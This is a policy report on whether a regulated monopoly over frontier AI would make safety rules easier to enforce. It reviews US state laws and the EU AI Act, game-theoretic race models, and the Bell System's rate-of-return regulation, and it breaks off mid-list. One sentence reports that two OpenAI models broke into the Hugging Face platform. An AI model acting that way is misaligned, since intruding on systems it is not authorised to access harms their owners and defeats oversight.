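# Would a regulated monopoly over frontier AI make safety easier to enforce?

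## What a regulated monopoly is, and what "easier to enforce" means

A regulated monopoly is a single supplier that the law protects from rivals in exchange for public control of its conduct. Most Americans bought their telephone service, electricity and gas from such companies for much of the twentieth century. Some writers on AI policy want a similar arrangement for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several competing companies, usually called labs, build these models today. A government that wants the labs to follow safety rules has to watch all of them while each tries to get ahead of the others. Supporters of a monopoly think that the rules would be easier to enforce on one supervised developer.

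### The bargain

The company gets an exclusive right to serve some territory or market. That right depends on entry control, the legal power to stop others from supplying the same thing. In return, the company takes on duties that ordinary businesses don't have. It must serve everyone in its territory who asks and can pay, charge prices that a public commission approves, and meet the commission's standards of service. It cannot stop serving an unprofitable street, or charge one factory twice what the factory next door pays for the same supply. Investors get a fairly safe return, and customers, who have no other supplier, get some protection from the prices a monopolist would otherwise charge.

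The usual justification for a regulated monopoly is that the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a town of 10,000 homes needs water mains that cost $10 million a year to maintain, however many homes use them. One company can cover that cost at $1,000 a home. If a second company lays its own mains and takes half the customers, each company must spread $10 million over 5,000 homes, or $2,000 a home. In a natural monopoly, one firm's cost of supplying the whole demand Q, C(Q), is lower than C(q₁) + C(q₂) for every way of splitting Q between two firms. Competition in such a market either duplicates infrastructure or ends with one firm that can charge what it likes. Economists dispute whether AI development has this cost structure, but a legislature can protect a single supplier even where no natural monopoly exists.

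"Public utility" is a wider term than "regulated monopoly". In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) describes public utilities as businesses that provide essential services, on which many other activities depend, and in which competition works poorly. Railroads, telegraphs, banks and grain elevators have all been public utilities at some time, and many of those industries had several suppliers. Sitaraman includes markets that a few firms can serve efficiently as well as those that suit only one. So Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is not necessarily proposing a monopoly when he talks about intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water.

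Sitaraman also lists what lawmakers wanted from utility law: infrastructure built at scale, reliable service, fair prices, equal treatment of similar customers, access for everyone, and a check on concentrated economic power. Preventing accidents is not on the list. Utilities do have safety rules, but lawmakers designed the bargain mainly around price and service. People who propose it for frontier AI want it to improve safety, and its record on prices is weak evidence about how well it would do that.

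### Four arrangements that resemble it

People often run the regulated monopoly together with four other ways of controlling an industry.

| Arrangement | Number of developers | Owner | What holds a developer to safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated monopoly | One; the law bars rivals | Private investors | An outside regulator with power over prices and conduct |
| State ownership | Usually one | The government | Officials of the same government that owns it |
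| Licensing | Several | Private investors | A license that the regulator can refuse or withdraw |
| Joint consortium | One shared body, sometimes alongside its members' own work | Member companies or governments | The members' agreement and the general law |
| Voluntary pledges | Any number | Private investors | Reputation |

A "single project" is any arrangement in which one body does all frontier AI development in a country or alliance, regardless of who owns that body. A regulated monopoly would be a single project, and so would a state laboratory with no private competitors. A consortium is a single project only if its members shut down their own programs. The American chipmakers that founded the research consortium Sematech in 1987 did not do this; they shared some research but kept competing to sell chips.

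Licensing is the arrangement that matters most for the enforcement argument, because it also controls entry. A licensing authority admits every developer that meets its standard and keeps out the rest. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how this might work for AI. Labs would register with a regulator and report to it, so that it could see what they were doing. A supervisory authority could identify and punish violations, or the government could require a license to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. None of these powers requires a monopoly. A fair test therefore compares a monopoly with several labs under a competent licensing authority, which would be harder to improve on than several labs under no rules.

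Voluntary pledges are the weakest of the five. The federal government still relies on self-regulation, which Anderljung and colleagues thought was a useful first step but unlikely to be enough.

### Who builds frontier AI, and which rules bind them

As of December 2026, the main American labs are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Leaders of all five signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large general-purpose models.

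No federal statute sets safety rules for these models. That same month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The binding American rules come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, though the Illinois law's heaviest duties don't apply until 2028.

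*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws. All of them cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put most of the burden on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, which California and Illinois define as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Labs must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. Only Illinois will require a yearly independent outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, because labs offer the same models across the country.

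This standard is unusual because each lab writes its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California lets the companies design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and gives public bodies the means to check them. The bill includes a civil penalty for a lab that breaks its own framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. But California sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The states hold each lab to procedures and to its own promises. A common rule, meaning one binding limit that applies equally to every lab, would go further.

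The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrections (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). The Act also covers foreign companies that supply the European market. The Commission can restrict a model's access to that market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act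 Newsletter #115*).

### The case for one developer, and three worries about it

Supporters of a monopoly first argue that it would prevent racing, in which labs develop faster than they would jointly choose because each fears losing to a rival. A lab that wants two more months of testing may skip them if it expects a competitor to release first. A lone developer has no rival to beat. The regulator would also have one site to inspect and one management to hold responsible. Inspectors could work at the site permanently, learn one set of methods well and compare each model with the one before it. After an accident, nobody could dispute whose model caused it, and the directors could not argue that someone else would have released the same thing a week later.

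Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralizing the development of human-level AI, accepts the core of this argument but suggests that the gain from removing rivals may be modest. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation can slow a race between several labs. Competition also pushes labs to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, if only to look responsible.

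The advantage of having a single site to inspect is also smaller than it seems, because a project that absorbed five labs would have roughly the staff and computers of all five. Forethought makes this point about security, where some of the exposure to attack grows with the number of people and buildings, not the number of organizations. The same is probably true of inspection. A regulator would have one set of procedures to learn instead of five, but about as many experiments to examine.

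Critics of regulated monopolies have three standard worries. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator depends on the company for information and often for technical staff, and the company cares intensely about decisions that most citizens never hear of. A monopolist has an extra reason to win over its regulator, because the regulator protects its exclusive right. Sitaraman notes that some people regard all of public utility law as a product of capture, because businesses can benefit from regulation.

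Another worry is stagnation. Forethought expects that a centralized project would be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. Slower growth in dangerous abilities is part of what many supporters want, but a comfortable monopolist could also be slow to find better ways to test and control models.

The last is abuse of power. A monopolist in an ordinary industry can overcharge, cut output or favor its friends. Forethought sees a larger danger with AI, because one project would control abilities that nobody else had, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It leans against centralizing mainly for this reason, but stresses that it is very unsure.

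### Five tests of enforcement

"Easier to enforce" bundles together several things that can move in opposite directions. Five tests separate them.

*Incentive* is what the developer gains by breaking a rule. A lab that skips a month of safety testing just before a rival's release may win customers for years, while a monopolist that skips a month of testing gets one extra month of sales.

*Visibility* is what the regulator can see. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, Gao reports. The EU's power to demand access took effect the following month, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

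*Sanction* is whether the regulator can use its penalties. A city may have the legal right to close its only electricity company, but both sides know the city needs the power. Another problem is the size of fines. The law firm ZwillGen gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The European maximum of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $15 million.

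*Coverage* is whether the rule applies to everyone able to build frontier AI. A lab with revenue of $400 million is exempt from the heaviest duties in all three American states, however capable its model is.

*Independence* is whether the enforcer is free from the influence of the companies it regulates. By the time Singer and colleagues published their report on how California should check the labs, one person who wrote or advised on it had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either move was improper, but few people have expertise in this field, and the labs hire many of them. Under a monopoly, anyone who wanted to move from government into frontier development would have only one possible employer.

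Supporters of a monopoly argue mostly from incentive and visibility. Some critics worry about independence, because the monopoly could capture its regulator, and others worry about sanction, because it could become too important to punish. Supporters and critics can both be right. Coverage is a separate problem, because a US monopoly has no legal force in China and lasts at home only as long as the government can keep other developers out.

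### Enforceable rules and safe outcomes

A rule can be easy to enforce and do little for safety. Anyone can check online whether a lab has published its framework. Judging whether the precautions in it would stop a dangerous model takes far more work, and Moses thinks the labs' own risk reports consistently underestimate the threats. A government could get every lab to comply with a publication rule and still learn little about its chances of avoiding a disaster.

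The structure of the industry can also change the level of danger, whether or not developers comply with the rules. Forethought suggests that centralizing Western development might prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal the resulting models. The danger could then grow even if the monopolist followed every rule. Conversely, a developer with no rivals might slow down voluntarily, which would make the public safer without any enforcement.

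Much also depends on what the government wants. It could use its control over a single developer to require more testing if it is cautious, or less if worry about a foreign competitor makes it impatient.

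## Models of a race: what changes when there is only one lab

The best argument for a monopoly is that it would end racing, and several researchers have modeled this argument mathematically. Their models help show how much of the danger comes from rivalry, and whether a binding rule on several labs would remove as much of that danger as a monopoly would.

### A race to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where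 e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. When μ is high, capability decides the race more than corner-cutting does. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his coauthors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team's expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ is larger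 than en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With e = 1 and μ = 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A lone team has nobody to overtake, so it gains nothing by lowering s and chooses complete safety. This makes monopoly look safer than it would be, because the only drawback of precautions in the model is that they set a team back in the race. A real monopolist would still save money and time by skipping them.

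The paper's best-known finding is that risk can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team considers only its lead over the second team, Δ, and sets its safety at Δ/e, so a smaller lead makes it less safe. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, and it is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and talent matters a lot. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and in a large field a weak team seldom wins. At e = 1 and μ = 10, the formula gives a risk of 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to change the number of teams.

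### What a month of delay has to buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose their speed instead of their precautions. The race covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power it uses to make its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A faster lab finishes sooner but has less time to build up safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's business.

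A lab in this position will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. How much is enough depends on these quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a lab loses by getting its payoff a month later.
- B is the value of the business that every surviving lab keeps, whoever wins.
- Π is the extra prize for the lab that wins commercial leadership.
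- π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value.
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest. A month's head start raises a lab's odds against any one rival by roughly the fraction κ.
- V is the "value of a month", the amount of danger that disappears if every lab takes a month longer.

Gan adds up the risk over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). V measures how much one more month lowers H. A V of 1% means a reduction of 0.01, or about one percentage point of probability when the total risk is small.

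Suppose all the labs are equally advanced and one considers arriving a month later. Its systems account for 1/N of the industry's danger, so the delay lowers the hazard by V/N, but the lab loses r because it has to wait for its money.

The lab also loses part of its chance at the prize. Level labs each win with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiply this by the prize Π, divide by what the lab expects to own, Π/N + B, and the loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N of the lab's value. The lab accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

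V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. The first term is Nr instead of r because the lab gets the whole benefit of arriving early but bears only one Nth of the danger its haste creates. The second term appears because a lab that speeds up takes the prize from its rivals, which benefits the lab but not the industry as a whole.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. The hazard falls by the full V, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the only downside is the wait. The labs would jointly accept the month's delay if V ≥ r.

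Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at 3B. The prize share π is then 0.6 with two labs, 0.5 with three and about 0.43 with four. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs (0.5% + 4.5%), about 8.3% for three (0.75% + 7.5%) and 10.6% for four (1.0% + 9.6%), compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Three racing labs therefore each turn down a month of delay 30 times as valuable as one they would accept together.

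| Arrangement | Hurdle (hazard removed per month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
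| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs with a research share of only 0.06% still finish, because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a tiny share of it eventually becomes a lot. Few governments would wait that long. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the risk is 47%.

The 75% risk for three racing labs is an input that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with a risk of 25% at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. That is still a large proportional reduction, but it amounts to 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the hurdle for three racing labs is only 1.7% a month.

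Which cause of racing matters more also depends on the full-speed risk. When that risk is 75%, the contest for the prize explains about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule, and the rest comes from each lab ignoring most of the danger it creates. When the risk is 25%, the contest explains only 44%. These figures are averages, because each cause's share depends on which one Gan removes first. The split matters for policies that address only one cause. A law that made each lab count all the danger from its own research but left the prize alone would reduce the risk in the 75% case to 33%.

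### One careful lab, and audits for all of them

A common rule works this well only if it binds every lab. Gan models three racing labs and forces only one to cut its research to 0.06%. The other two also slow down, but only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it applies to all three.

In the model, audits don't fix the problem either. Gan applies it to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. If the audits pushed every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by raising capability research to 75%, all the computing power they had left, and the risk would be 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. If audits made safety research more productive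 instead, racing labs would lose between 26% and 34% of the benefit by going faster. The model doesn't include auditors, so it can't be used to predict whether the accord's audits will find anything, but it suggests that good audits would leave the labs with as much reason to hurry as before.

Gan finds one other way to lower the hurdle to r. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would suffer the full danger of its own discoveries. But real labs publish late or keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

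### Setting N = 1

Gan derives the racing hurdle for two or more labs, and this report extends it to a monopoly. With N = 1, the term κ(N − 1)π is zero because there is no other lab to take the prize from, and Nr becomes r. A monopolist therefore accepts a month of delay if V ≥ r.

This is the same condition as for a common rule, so a monopolist would choose the same 69 months and run the same 6% risk as three labs under one binding limit. That is a large improvement on the race but no improvement on a common rule.

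Still, labs have to follow the rule, and a monopolist has less incentive to break it. Suppose three labs are following the common rule and one of them secretly arrives a month early. By the same formula, its value rises by 0.25% from getting its money sooner and 2.5% from its better odds of winning, and falls by about 0.08% from its share of the extra danger, for a net gain of roughly 2.7%. A monopolist that did the same would gain 0.25% and lose 0.25%, so it would keep to this limit without inspection or penalties. The three labs need an inspector who can catch them and a penalty that outweighs the gain.

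On incentives, supporters of a monopoly are right that a single developer is easier to hold to a limit on speed. But the model doesn't show that a monopoly would be safer than a well-enforced common rule. The choice between the two depends on how hard the common rule is to enforce, which the model doesn't cover because it has no regulator.

The tie between them also depends on how Gan counts danger. In the main model, three labs working at a given pace are together exactly as dangerous as one lab working at that pace. Gan also tries a version in which every lab adds its own danger, so closing two of the three removes two thirds of the risk at any given pace. Because it faces less danger, a lone lab would then finish in 55 months with a risk of about 4%, compared with 6% for three labs under a common rule. Having fewer labs does reduce risk in this version, but the reduction is small next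 to the 75% risk in the race.

### What the result leaves out

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and its most important number, the strength of competition for the prize (κ), is circular. Nobody has measured κ, so Gan chooses the value that makes three labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research, which is the share the scenario assumes for racing labs. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but not whether it is that strong. For some inputs no value of κ works, for example if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

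Gan's model holds safety spending at 5% in every row of the table, so the comparison covers only speed. A real monopolist might spend more, because it could afford to, or less, because its customers couldn't leave for a safer product.

Gan also gives each lab its own computers and doesn't pool them when the number of labs changes. A monopolist formed by merger would own all the computers its predecessors had. In the model this makes little difference, because a lab with three times the computing power can keep the same pace with a research share one-third as large. In practice, the pooled computers would let an impatient owner or government go much faster than any single lab can today.

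The model's most serious omission is harm to everyone else. A lab avoids catastrophe because it would lose its own business, and a monopolist ignores other people's deaths just as a racing lab does. The monopolist in the example is patient only because it faces a 75% chance of losing everything. Gan notes that the value of a month is proportional to the hazard. If the cumulative risk at full speed were below about 4%, V would fall below 0.25%, and the monopolist would have no financial reason to go slower than the three racing labs. Most people would not accept a 4% chance of catastrophe so that a company could be paid earlier.

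The discount rate raises the same problem. Gan's 0.25% a month is 3% a year, which is low for a risky private company. If a monopolist's investors wanted 12% a year, its discount rate would be 1% a month, and its risk would be above 12% instead of 6%. A regulator that wanted more caution than the owners did would have to impose it, whether there was one lab or three. The monopolist would resist less because, as long as haste adds to the danger, it can never gain more than the monthly discount rate by finishing a month early, while a racing lab could gain up to 2.75%.

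The one-lab case also leaves out foreign rivals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect a single American project to make safeguards easier to apply centrally but leave an international arms race in place. In Gan's model, a national monopoly with one equal competitor abroad is still in a two-lab race, with a hurdle of 5.0% and a risk of 53%. A common rule that covered only American labs would have the same gap.

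### Are two labs better than five?

This section has so far compared one lab with several. A government might instead allow some mergers and stop at two or three labs, and the models give conflicting results for that case.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, support consolidation in some circumstances. They study firms racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Unlike Gan, they treat the industry's resources as a fixed pool that the firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took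 part, so it may as well try to win.

Whether giving firms more resources helps depends on the same critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, more computing power for each can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of it on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. She and her coauthors also see merit in a cautious public project alongside private firms, because it might make those firms more careful. Neither idea requires a monopoly. Dziuda and her coauthors are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company, as long as its rivals believe the commitment.

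A year earlier, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. A single developer is also safest in that model, but two competitors are the worst case, and further competitors make everyone more careful. Each player chooses how few restrictions to put on its technology, and only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk of catastrophe, so an extra player adds no danger of its own. If the players care much less about winning than about surviving, the temptation to be a little more reckless than the others is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This expression falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage seldom changes who wins in a large field.

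This ordering doesn't hold under all assumptions. In Polborn's own formula, three players are more reckless than two when winning matters ten times as much to them as avoiding catastrophe. In the version of Gan's model where each lab adds its own danger, competitive pressure is strongest with three labs and weaker with four or five, though the total risk still rises with every lab.

A government that merged five labs into two could make the race safer or more reckless, depending on facts that nobody has established, such as how much winning is worth and whether each lab adds danger of its own. In theory, going from two labs to one is much more likely to improve safety, because it removes the rival altogether.

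### Rivals that restrain each other

Competitors may also slow down without a merger or a law, because a catastrophe would ruin them all. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares two such firms with a monopolist. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good, then keeps earning from what it has built. The danger ends once both have stopped. A monopolist keeps going only while a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than it raises the risk of losing everything.

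If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, two competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They go no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop even if it expected the rival to advance no further. That point can be close to the monopolist's stopping point. In one example, two firms sell the same product, and better technology lowers their costs. The monopolist stops at 0.511 on the scale of technology, and the two firms stop at 0.588 at most. The example assumes a constant hazard, so the chance of disaster is 22.5% under the monopolist and at most 25.5% under competition. In other examples the two points are the same, so a monopoly would not reduce the risk.

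This depends on each firm learning quickly and reliably that its rival has stopped. If the news comes too slowly, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. The same thing happens if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is reckless and will never stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms slow down and speed up again as they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached, and keeping to that level is what they call pacing. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the "effective hazard", a single risk rate that summarizes how dangerous racing would be:

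- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up a permanent pace together.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace. A single owner of both firms would also prefer the race, so a merger would not produce restraint. Above 1, the firms have enough reason to hold back on their own. A monopoly or a common rule is most useful in between, where both firms would be better off pacing but may end up racing because each expects the other to. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. This difference of only 1.5%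 is enough to keep the race going.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals can't see their progress during this period. A firm that cheats during a hidden period of length L builds a lead of L(1 − g). With g = ½ and a six-month delay, it gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before anyone can respond. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, track their unreleased models.

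Armstrong and his coauthors had warned that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion because their firms keep watching and responding, so each can slow down when it sees the other do so. Labs that release new models every few months are in the same position as those firms. An inspector who could see inside all the labs, and tell each one that the others were keeping to the agreed pace, might achieve much of the slowdown expected from a monopoly while leaving several labs in business.

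## The Bell System: how a telephone monopoly was regulated, 1913 to 1984

The race models suggest that a monopolist would be easier to hold to a limit on speed, but they don't include a regulator. The Bell System, which provided most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century, was regulated for decades. American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) owned the system, which included local telephone companies, a long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs. Regulators mostly tried to control its prices, and telephone failures seldom killed anyone, so the case is weak evidence about preventing catastrophes. It is better evidence about how much officials could learn about the workings of one large company, and about what happened when that company decided which outside equipment was safe.

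### How AT&T got its monopoly

In the early 1900s AT&T bought many independent telephone companies and took a controlling stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company. The Justice Department objected. On December 19, 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general and offered to sell the Western Union stock, stop buying independent telephone companies, and connect them to AT&T's long-distance lines. In a letter the same day, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson called it "very gratifying" that the company would volunteer to adjust to competition.

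The Kingsbury Commitment did less for competition than Wilson expected. An FCC statement on its centenary describes it as a milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market. The commitment set the terms on which AT&T bought out rivals for the next two decades, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Between 1914 and 1917, AT&T bought about 221,000 telephone stations and sold about 43,000, according to the online book *History of Computer Communications*. In 1921 Congress ended the commitment and let telephone companies merge if state authorities and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) agreed. By 1934 the ICC had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions.

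The Communications Act of 1934 gave federal telephone regulation to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and required interstate charges to be "just and reasonable". State commissions continued to regulate calls within their states. By the mid-1960s Bell supplied about 85% of American telephone service and some 2,300 independent companies the rest, according to the FCC's *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. and the Associated Bell System Companies* (1967). Interstate and foreign service made up only about a quarter of Bell's operations, so the FCC and the states each oversaw only part of the company.

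The Justice Department sued again in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. A 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric. In exchange, AT&T agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and to license its existing patents.

### Costs plus a return

Regulators set Bell's prices by rate-of-return regulation, in which a firm recovers its costs plus an allowed profit on its invested capital. The formula is

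allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed return × rate base).

The rate base is the invested capital on which the firm may earn its return. It includes the money invested in telephone lines, exchanges, buildings and other assets, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid for. Operating costs include wages, repairs, taxes and each year's depreciation.

For example, a telephone company with operating costs of $700 million a year, a rate base of $2 billion and an allowed return of 8% may collect $700 million + 0.08 × $2 billion = $860 million a year. If it has 10 million customers, they pay an average of $86 a year. The regulator uses the company's costs in a sample year to set prices that should bring in $860 million, and doesn't change them until the next review.

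Nicholas Johnson, an FCC commissioner, thought officials and reporters paid too much attention to the percentage rate of return. In his dissent in the FCC's *American Telephone & Telegraph Co., Charges for Domestic Telephone Service* (1971), he imagined a company whose equipment would cost $50 billion to replace but would fetch only $20 billion if sold. At a return of 10%, its profit is $5 billion or $2 billion, depending on which figure the regulator accepts as the rate base. Cutting the return on the larger figure from 10% to 8% would save customers only $1 billion.

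### Safety equipment and safety work

This formula treats two kinds of safety spending differently. Suppose the company in the example can raise money at 6% and spends $100 million on fireproof exchange equipment. The equipment joins the rate base at the next review. In the first year, the company earns $8 million on it and pays investors $6 million, leaving an extra $2 million. That gain shrinks a little each year as the equipment wears out. Customers also repay the original $100 million through depreciation.

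Now suppose the company could spend $10 million a year on more inspectors instead. At the next review, the regulator adds $10 million to operating costs, so the company recovers what it spends but earns nothing extra. Prices stay the same between reviews, which gives the company a reason to cut this spending. If it cuts $10 million a year of inspections just after a review, and the next review is three years away, it keeps $30 million before tax. If it hires more inspectors between reviews, it pays for them itself until the next one.

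Rate-of-return regulation therefore favors safety measures that a company can buy and install over those that depend on continuing work. Much of the work of testing an AI model is staff time, which would be an operating cost.

Electricity provides some evidence for the preference. American coal plants could meet limits on sulfur pollution by burning low-sulfur coal or by installing scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala 2014) compared plants that left this kind of price regulation in the late 1990s and 2000s with similar plants nearby that stayed in it. The regulated plants were more likely to install scrubbers, and the deregulated plants were more likely to switch to low-sulfur coal. A scrubber costs around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, or $200 million for a 500-megawatt plant. Because either method could meet the limit, the regulated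 plants' preference raised costs without necessarily making the air dirtier. The preference is more dangerous where safety depends on inspection and repair that no equipment can replace.

Price caps are the main alternative. The regulator sets a starting price and lets it rise each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, X, for expected efficiency gains. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, the $86 bill may rise by 1%, to $86.86. The formula doesn't depend on what the company spends, so padding the rate base doesn't let it raise prices until the regulator resets the cap. Britain adopted this system for British Telecom in 1984.

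A price cap gives a company less reason to favor capital spending but more reason to skimp on safety. If the cap lasts five years, a company that cuts inspections by $10 million a year from the start keeps $50 million, and it also gains by postponing the fireproof equipment. Rate-of-return regulation has the same effect when reviews are far apart, because the price is fixed between them. Under either system, a regulator who cares about safety needs separate safety standards and people to check that the company meets them.

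### The Averch–Johnson effect

Economists call a regulated monopoly's preference for capital the Averch–Johnson effect. Averch and Johnson (1962) modeled such a monopoly in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* and applied the model to the telephone and telegraph industry.

The firm uses capital K and labor. Each dollar of capital costs r a year, which is what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The regulator lets the firm earn up to s on each dollar. Since nobody knows r exactly, and a firm that earns less than r cannot raise money, the regulator usually sets s a little higher. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, explains the result with a hill-shaped profit curve, and the argument goes as follows:

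1. When the firm earns the most it may, its revenue minus its labor costs equals sK. After it pays rK for its capital, its profit is (s − r)K. Every extra dollar of capital adds s − r to profit, provided that the firm can still earn s on all of it.
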